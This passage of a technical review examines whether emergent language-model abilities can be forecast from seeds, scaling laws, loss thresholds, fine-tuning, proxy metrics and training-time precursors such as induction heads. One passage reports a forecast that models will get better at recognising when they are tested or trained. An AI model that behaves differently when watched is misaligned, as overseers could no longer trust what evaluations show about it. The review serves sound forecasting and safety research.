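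Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so consistently when questions made up 10% of the data.

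The loss on the questions also showed separate groups, while the training loss did not. But the experiment mainly measures whether a model relearns a question format, and randomising its last layers is a much smaller change than retraining from a new seed.

### When the right attention pattern forms

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when each training run acquires an ability, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and choose the right name from two. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token, and they counted an ability as present once the model ranked that token first.

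All ten runs at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the copying example, but some runs of smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. This probability is a continuous measure of a single token, so strict scoring doesn't explain the rise. But Pythia's checkpoints are widely spaced, so the rise could have taken as many as two billion tokens.

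To find out what had changed, the researchers used a form of activation patching between checkpoints instead of between prompts. They transplanted attention patterns, one head at a time, from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the one before it. They then transplanted together the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the correct token, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right place. For copying, the 16 heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. In the test with names, one head attended strongly to "John" in the earlier checkpoint and to the correct answer, "Mary", in the later one.

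The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The patterns also came from a checkpoint only slightly later in training. The result shows what the earlier model lacked, but the method can't be used to forecast a capability because it requires a checkpoint that has already succeeded.

Some of the randomness may also be specific to individual prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that a run could learn different examples of the same task at different times. For seven of the 410-million-parameter models, they compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts. On average, 23% of the combined heads for two prompts were important for both, compared with 5% expected by chance. A score averaged over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than the score on one prompt and vary less between seeds. This may be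 why van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark scores began to beat chance at a similar step in most runs.

### What makes a pattern hard to learn

Because language has no single correct attention pattern, Baherwani and colleagues also designed two tasks that have one. In the first, a one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to predict output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in jumps as the network found the relevant bits for one output after another, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

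They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them each output depended on. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, it had the most difficulty when each output depended on about half the bits, which is also when there are the most possible combinations (12,870 ways to choose eight bits, compared with 560 for three). With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

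The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. Although this pattern is simple, the initial plateau grew in proportion to the length of the row, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing its attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules or colours generally did not affect the plateau, which suggests that the network was struggling to learn where to attend rather than what to compute.

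More attention heads improved learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will find it. If each head independently had a 5% chance, 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and 32 heads 81% of the time. This would explain why larger models learn such abilities earlier and more often, but it remains a hypothesis. Extra layers didn't help with the parity task, which networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn. The positions a head must attend to are fixed in these tasks, whereas an induction head has to find the right position from the content of the text. The researchers say it is an open question whether their findings apply to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

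### What can a forecaster still predict?

If a training run's outcome depends partly on its random seed, a forecast should give a probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do. In their experiments, both mostly changed gradually with model size, so extrapolating them to larger models might work even where extrapolating a single run would fail. However, they described the trend after measuring every size, and didn't test whether results from smaller models could predict those from larger ones.

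Estimating the probability takes many runs. If seven out of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63–76%. Most developers can afford to train their largest model only once, and a single result can't show whether a forecast of 70% was accurate. To test their forecasts, they would have to make them for many abilities and check whether about 70% of the abilities rated at 70% appeared.

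Rare successes in small models could also provide an early warning. If 2% of small runs acquire an ability, a researcher would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn it. In Zhao's addition task, the seed mattered most at intermediate sizes, where models were just becoming able to learn the longer sums. It mattered little in models too small to learn them, and even less in models large enough that nearly every run succeeded.

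## Can loss and smaller models forecast what a larger model will do?

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to estimate how often an ability would appear. Developers of large models usually have only a few smaller runs to extrapolate from, and loss is the property they can extrapolate best.

### Extrapolating the loss

One common scaling law predicts the final loss, L, from compute alone (C, the amount of calculation used in training):

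L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect model couldn't be certain that the next word after "cream and" is "sugar".

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and finish with losses of 3.50, 2.90 and 2.48. The second drop, 0.42, is 70% of the first, 0.60. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute must therefore leave 70% of the avoidable loss. This requires c to be 1.50, which makes the avoidable losses 2.00, 1.40 and 0.98. Reaching a million units takes four more tenfold increases, so the avoidable loss should fall to 0.98 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the total loss to 1.74. If the third run had finished at 2.49 instead of 2.48, the same calculation would have given a total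 loss of 1.80. Developers fit the curve to more than three runs to reduce such errors.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, using only models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it was very accurate. The report doesn't disclose the fitted constants or GPT-4's compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

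### From loss to a task score

Forecasting a larger model's score on a task takes two steps. The first is to predict the model's loss from its training compute, and the second is to convert that loss into a score, using the relationship between loss and score in existing models. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score, and the steeper the curve relating score to loss, the larger the resulting error.

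Take a multiple-choice test with four options, on which models start at 25% and level off at 95%. Suppose the score follows

score = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^((L − 1.77)/0.03))

The table shows what happens if the true loss is 0.06 higher than forecast, the same error that one slightly different run caused above.

| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.74 | 76% | 44% |
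| 1.50 | 95% | 95% |

The error makes no difference on the flat parts of the curve but puts the forecast off by 32 points in the middle. The same error would matter less there if the curve were gentler. A forecaster who has only models with losses above 2.00 is worse off, because those models all score 25% and their scores don't show where the rise will begin.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It chose a measure that changes smoothly. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Averaged over a group of problems, it roughly followed

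−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

For example, a typical pass rate of 1% makes the left side 4.6. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that number, the typical pass rate rises to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The rise looks abrupt, but it is easy to extrapolate because the logarithm halves at each step.

OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information available before it began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows that the predictions closely matched GPT-4's results on the third-easiest group. It describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

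This is a real forecast across model sizes, but it covered only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a pass rate can't be estimated when the rate is practically zero. The method therefore predicted how much an existing ability would improve, not whether a new one would appear. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, smaller models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

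### Abilities at a loss threshold

The second curve would be easier to use if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this with more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same data mixture, tokeniser and architecture. On 12 English and Chinese benchmarks, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on.

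On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers suspect that these four are harder. Test format doesn't explain the difference, because a reading-comprehension benchmark in nearly the same format as the English exam questions improved from the start.

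Once a threshold is known, a scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it. In the made-up example above, a loss of 2.2 would require about 880 units. But researchers found this threshold by training models that crossed it, and they could not have told from the flat scores beforehand that it would be 2.2 rather than 1.9. The threshold also doesn't apply to models trained on other text, since the same loss may represent much better or worse prediction on one collection than on another. The paper adds that further thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

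### How often is the relationship regular?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that task performance scales predictably. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) scaled regularly, meaning that the score changed linearly with an exponential function of the loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

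Even the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a conclusion. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to when it was measured on computer code. Both comparisons used the same models and scores.

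Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks used in both Gadre's study and a later one, and show three on which the trends differed. The trend on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was irregular in Gadre's study and regular in the later one, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's study, because the later models covered too narrow a range of losses.

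The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models, so 39% is not a fixed success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. For now, a developer can't assume that a task will scale regularly just because it did in someone else's experiment.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a future ability

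When every available model scores at chance on a task, there is no curve to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created one by fine-tuning models on the task. Scores then began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began in even weaker models.

They describe a task score as flat down to some loss E, then rising in a straight line:

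score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score at chance level and A is the steepness of the rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

Here C is a fitted constant, not compute. Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. These points fit the formula with α = 1. Extrapolating to 10 examples gives 2.0, the forecast loss at which scores start to rise for a model given 10 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

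Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, whose scores without fine-tuning were close to chance. They compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. By leaving out later checkpoints, they tested how early the method would have worked:

| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful model used |
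|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the made-up scaling law above, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about four times as much compute, which is roughly the longest lead in the table. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1. But the larger models already existed, and the researchers compared different formulas on the same four benchmarks, so some of the accuracy may come from choosing a formula when the results were already known.

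They also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. They predicted that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or reveals an ability the model already has, like those hidden in Park's diffusion models. They also warn that fine-tuning on a single task may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

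### Signals closer to the task

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a written solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this idea to replace the loss with measures more closely related to the task. They give a model a solution written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model, and record what the model predicts at each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens, with more weight on common tokens.

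Researchers tested forecasts within a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten benchmarks, they chose a measure and fitted its relationship to accuracy on that benchmark, using checkpoints up to step 80,000. They then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute.

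Results on individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the new method's prediction was off by 0.3 points and the prediction from loss by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the new method was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues say it was comparable to the best alternative on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenBookQA result. They haven't tested whether these fitted curves hold across model sizes.

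Another of their experiments does predict across model sizes. It uses tiny models to predict which of two collections of training text will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. The best of 80 measures was right for more than 85% of pairs among 25 collections. It was identified as the best only after the results were known, so a new forecast would probably be somewhat less accurate. Choosing between two collections is also easier than predicting a score, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change the choice.

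### What a compute budget can buy

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after fine-tuning and other post-training. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the scores of existing open models. For example, with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curves give 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

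They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a share of 96% means that twice as many models as intended scored above the curve, and a curve drawn far too high would also be off by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second error measure that penalises curves for being too high, which also stayed fairly stable on these four benchmarks.

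In mathematics, newer models beat the old curve more often than they would if it still held. The estimated score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast from compute alone can therefore go badly wrong when training methods improve. The tests between periods also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had used, so they measure how well the curves hold over time, not how well they extrapolate to larger models.

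### A forecast that something will appear

In a 2026 post for OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that AI developers should publish a shared measure of how well their pretrained models predict text. He proposes log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. As a first step, he gives figures for OpenAI's models on its internal code. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

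| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities in the post |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68–0.70 (future models) | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not named |

Pachocki says he doesn't know what the capabilities in the last row will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He reasons that past reductions in loss brought surprising abilities, so the next one probably will too. This supports a forecast that new abilities will appear, but predicting which ones would require a curve relating loss to a particular ability. He accepts that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier loss values, so the abilities in those rows were matched to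 loss values after the fact.

The forecast is also hard to score because the post doesn't define "transformative". Almost any impressive result from a model in that range could count as a success. The forecast would be properly testable if it listed tasks that current models can't do, with a probability for each. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested or trained, which is more specific, though he gives no number for it.

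Even a forecast this vague could be useful for safety. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company can decide to test the next model more widely before using it, even if it doesn't know which ability will appear.

He lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different training and evaluation data, which makes their figures difficult to compare.
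- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so progress on perplexity will appear to slow as models approach it, even if small gains then bring larger leaps in ability.

The 0.68–0.70 range is hard to interpret because the minimum loss, c in the scaling law, is unknown. If c is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss, but if c is 0.30, it removes only 15%. The first weakness is also serious, since Lourie and colleagues showed that changing the evaluation text can reverse which models seem to improve faster. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of those models' training data.

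### Which texts will a model memorise?

A developer may want to know whether a model will memorise something specific, such as a person's contact details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict this for individual passages in Pythia's training data. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

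The forecast was that the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise whatever a model trained with less compute had already memorised. That model was either a smaller one after full training or the large one partway through training. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model did memorise, and recall is the share of its memorised passages that were predicted. The compute column uses the paper's approximation that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

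| Cheaper model | Share of full compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 2.8 billion, fully trained | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, 16% trained | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, 58% trained | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12 billion, 86% trained | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

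If a cheaper model has memorised a passage, the large model will almost certainly memorise it too. But a developer who wants to prevent leaks needs high recall, because missing a passage could mean training an expensive model that reveals private information. Recall exceeded 90% only when most of the training was complete.

In 2026, Biderman and colleagues summarised the result as showing that partly trained checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models. In the table, this holds for precision when the checkpoint and the smaller model each use 58% of the compute, but the smaller model has higher recall. The checkpoint comparison covered only the first 23 million passages in the training order, so the two recall figures may not be directly comparable.

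Biderman and colleagues had suggested putting sensitive text early in training, so that checkpoints could show in time whether the model was memorising it. They relied on the Pythia finding, since contradicted, that a passage's position in training has no effect on memorisation. According to the 2026 paper, other researchers have since found that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, gradually forget early text unless they see it again, and memorise sharply more at the end. An early checkpoint could therefore give false alarms about text that the model will forget, and it can't show which later text the model will memorise. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise, without training it in full, is still an open problem according to the paper.

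## Can the moment when an ability appears be forecast?

Forecasts from loss and smaller models concern how capable a model will be once training ends. A developer would also like to know when during training an ability will appear, for example to pause the run and test for it. Researchers have found many quantities that change before a jump in performance, but a forecast must also predict when the jump will happen. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes standards for such forecasts and applies them to induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences.

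### What a timing forecast has to report

The forecaster has to define the event before seeing the run. In the language-model experiments, Howe counts copying as present once a score passes a fixed level at two checks in a row. An earlier definition set the level at half the run's best score, but it failed when one Pythia model had an outlying score late in training. That definition also could not be used during a live run, because nobody knows the best score until the end.

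The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. A forecaster also needs runs in which the ability never appears, because only those can show how often the alarm is false. Some of these runs may have stopped before the ability had time to appear, so an alarm in them could be right. Runs that the researcher has deliberately blocked from acquiring the ability are therefore the most useful. Howe sets thresholds on one group of runs and allows false alarms on at most 5% of the runs without the event. The forecast should be an interval, and the researcher should check how often new events fall inside it.

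A high correlation between alarm times and event times guarantees none of this. Suppose an ability arrives at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000 in three runs. Alarms raised 1,000 steps early correlate perfectly with these times, but so do alarms raised 10 steps early, when the jump is already under way. The correlation also leaves out runs in which the ability never arrives, so a rule could have a perfect correlation and still raise false alarms often.

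### Forecasts made before training

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict the date from the training setup alone. If B is the number of sequences per update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads should begin to form after U updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed to reach the same point by about 23%. But each update covers twice as much text, so training takes about 55% more tokens.

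They fitted the equation to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Most were GPT-2-style models they had trained on a billion tokens of English web text, and six were Pythia models. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy because batch size and sequence length are used to calculate both counts. In a stricter test, they repeatedly fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven, with an R² between 0.77 and 0.93.

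They also trained six of the configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the equation with the average observed times, which the paper gives as logarithms, apparently to base 10.

| Batch size | Sequence length | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
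| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The equation's predictions are roughly the right size across a 25-fold range, but two of the six are off by more than a third, even though one run of each configuration was among the 35 used for fitting. For the Pythia models, the equation predicts the jump at about step 390, but in Howe's measurements it falls between steps 512 and 1,000.

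The equation also predicts only one time for the heads to appear in each configuration, although in these experiments the seed changed that time by roughly 2–16% (one standard deviation). This variation is often smaller than the equation's error. Aoyama and colleagues warn that the equation may fail for very long sequences, where the right earlier token is harder to find, which could delay the heads again. They trained all their models with the same learning rate, so the equation has no term for it.

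Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. Here Aoyama and colleagues measure how often a token repeats an earlier one (frequency) and how often the same token follows it as before (reliability). They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of each and found a boundary at about

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. In a separate experiment with natural text, changing the share of passages that contained repeated word pairs altered how fast the heads strengthened but did not significantly affect when they began to form.

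### Forecasts made during a run

To predict differences between seeds, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. The ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As an early sign of copying, Howe used the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on, and counted the sign as present once a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

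The alarm times put the runs in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the event. A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even with the best possible loss threshold, which Howe chose after seeing the results. The slow early improvement in copying itself did not help predict the timing (a correlation of −0.03).

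Half the runs were used to set an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell inside it in all 15 of the others. Without the alarm, someone who had seen earlier runs of this configuration could have predicted step 6,525 every time and never been off by more than 875 steps. The precursor narrows that to about 150 steps either way, which is a real gain, but the event was already fairly predictable.

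Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new configurations. The table includes a later test of a revised rule.

| Test | What changed | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Seed only | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Blind test | Wider network, less repetition | The same | 10 of 10 |
| Blind test | A new artificial language | The same | 9 of 10 |
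| Blind test | A new learning rate | 1.11–1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

### When the precursor forms for another reason

A previous-token head may be useful for something other than copying. In the original language it had no other use. When Howe removed all repetition from the text, the head never formed and there were no false alarms in ten runs. Howe had expected the head to form anyway.

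The next language was designed to make the rule fail. Each next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a model needed a previous-token head even if it never learned to copy. Howe blocked ten runs from learning to copy, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten.

The revised rule requires the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying to pass their thresholds at the same check. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten runs without repetition in the original language. In ten runs that learned to copy, it ranked the runs perfectly by when copying appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had fixed this combination before running the test, though two earlier versions of the language had failed to produce a usable experiment.

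### Why a fixed number of steps fails

The interval of 825–1,125 steps also depends on how fast the model learns. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event about 2.3 times as long, and so did halving the batch size. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, which gives a new rule:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

For an alarm at step 5,000, the new rule predicts the event near step 5,950 and the old rule near step 5,975. But for an alarm at step 12,000 in a slower run, the new rule predicts step 14,280 and the old one step 12,975. Howe derived the ratio from data he had already seen, so the blind test at a new learning rate was its first real test. In all five runs, the event came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

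For an alarm at step 5,000, the official interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, four times the width of the original. The ratio would also be stable if a lower learning rate simply slowed the whole run by a constant factor. Howe suggests that competition between patterns to be learned sets the ratio, but leaves this as a hypothesis. The 80 runs also pool alarms from the simple rule in the original kind of language with alarms from the combined rule in the altered one, so it's unclear whether one ratio would suit the combined rule everywhere.

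### What went wrong on grokking

Howe first tried forecasting on 466 runs of grokking (delayed generalisation). Some of the networks learned modular arithmetic and others classified handwritten digits. The most successful forecaster combined several internal signals. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, on digit runs similar to those used to build it.

Weight norm is a good guide to when a network will generalise in ordinary training runs, but some of Howe's changes to the training procedure held the norm fixed, and forecasts that relied on it then gave no warning. A simple probe for the content the network had to learn still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms. Combining the probe with the range of weight norms in which earlier work had found generalisation possible gave a median warning of 12,400 steps. Thresholds did not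 transfer between the arithmetic and digit tasks.

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. Some runs that were blocked from generalising showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs showed before generalising. Another signal, which required no knowledge of the correct answers, mostly detected which runs Howe had altered. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs.

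### How much weight can this bear?

These are the most carefully scored timing forecasts so far, and the successes are easier to believe because the failures were published too. But they come from a single-author preprint from July 2026 about one ability in tiny models trained on artificial languages, and its title is much broader than that. The researcher also already knew the precursor from earlier work. The dated records of each prediction are in the author's own public repository, and no outside body confirms them. Other researchers should repeat the work, which would be cheap because all the training ran on one consumer graphics card.

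The claim of "certified" false-alarm rates is too strong. It rests on 33 blocked runs with no false alarms, counting only the rule that suited each language. With so few runs, the true rate could still be about 9%, above the 5% limit.

Checkpoints from larger models support the order of events but are too far apart to measure the timing. Howe checked public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, and the previous-token head came before copying in all of them. In OLMo 2, the head had formed by a billion tokens, while copying was still absent. The next checkpoint examined was at 21 billion tokens, too late to show how long before copying the head formed. Howe says that public suites can't test forecasts for individual seeds because they have one run per configuration. This overlooks the ten-seed Pythia runs by van der Wal and colleagues, though their checkpoints are also too far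 apart around the jump.

### Other early signals

Most earlier signals indicate whether an ability will appear, not when. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps of modular addition. They compared this with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Heat maps of the two measures looked similar, so early oscillations may help a researcher decide which runs are worth continuing. But a visual match gives no false-alarm rate, and oscillations also occurred without grokking at high learning rates. The researchers found that the time to generalise falls as a power of the share of examples used for training. Like the equation for induction heads, this relationship gives a single time for each setup.

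Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose a spectral warning based on an analogue of heat capacity, which in physics can change sharply near a phase transition. According to Howe, they found early signs in four settings but did not report lead times, false-alarm rates or a comparison with simpler signals. These are necessary because warnings can fail, as the 34,200-step warning did.

In a much larger study, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each. They predicted final accuracy from the first five epochs and the training settings, with an R² of 0.92–0.99 on configurations they had set aside. In the setup they examined most closely, one epoch was enough for an R² of about 0.95. Signals from inside the network, such as the consistency of its gradients, always improved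 the predictions, though sometimes negligibly. A predictor trained on one set of images was off by 31 percentage points on another, compared with about 4 for a predictor trained on the second set.

Image classifiers usually improve gradually, so their early accuracy helps predict their later accuracy. Early accuracy doesn't help in this way when an ability stays at zero and then jumps, and a forecast of accuracy at epoch 15 doesn't show when the jump will come.

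Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, show that a simple baseline can match a more complicated forecast. In 1,560 runs on artificial regression tasks, they predicted the final error from the run's history so far. After 12 of up to 240 epochs, their forecast was 30% more accurate than assuming that the current validation error would stay the same. After 48 epochs, they could no longer detect a difference in accuracy. A monitor that records a whole run should therefore be tested against a prediction from the latest checkpoint alone.

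### Abilities without a known precursor

Induction heads are a favourable case for forecasting because researchers already knew how they copy. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which internal structure forms before the ability appears. Howe regards finding that structure as a separate research problem that better scoring can't solve.

The equation from Aoyama and colleagues requires no precursor, only a test for the ability and many runs that acquire it at different times. This approach could work for other abilities that small models learn, but it won't work for those that appear only in the largest models, which developers train once.

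Another approach is to look for patterns in general measurements. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, in 40 runs of each task. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts checkpoints into a few states and estimates how training moves between them. On modular addition, some runs went straight from the initial state to the final one, while others took a detour and generalised thousands of epochs later. The fastest runs had a medium-sized drop in weight norm after memorising, and slower ones had a smaller or larger drop.

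This required no knowledge of how the network adds. But Hu and colleagues relate the time spent in each state over a whole run to when that run converged, and they say they are not forecasting from earlier steps. A forecast would have to identify the detour while it was happening. General signals can also detect a change in the training recipe instead of the approach of an ability, a problem Howe ran into.

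A third possibility is to test how quickly a checkpoint can learn the ability. Hofmann and Mäder copy a network partway through training, give the copy 100 updates on a new task, and measure how far its loss falls. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes some abilities appear in weaker models than they otherwise would. A developer could combine the two ideas by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on the ability and watching for the point at which the copies start to succeed. Neither study tests whether that point predicts when the original run will acquire the ability on its own. Testing this would require many runs with closely spaced checkpoints, including some runs in which the ability never appears. Researchers can easily block an ability that depends on repeated text by deleting that text. Blocking something like long-term planning would be much harder, since no one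 knows which training data to remove.

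## When the training data fit two rules, which one does a network learn?

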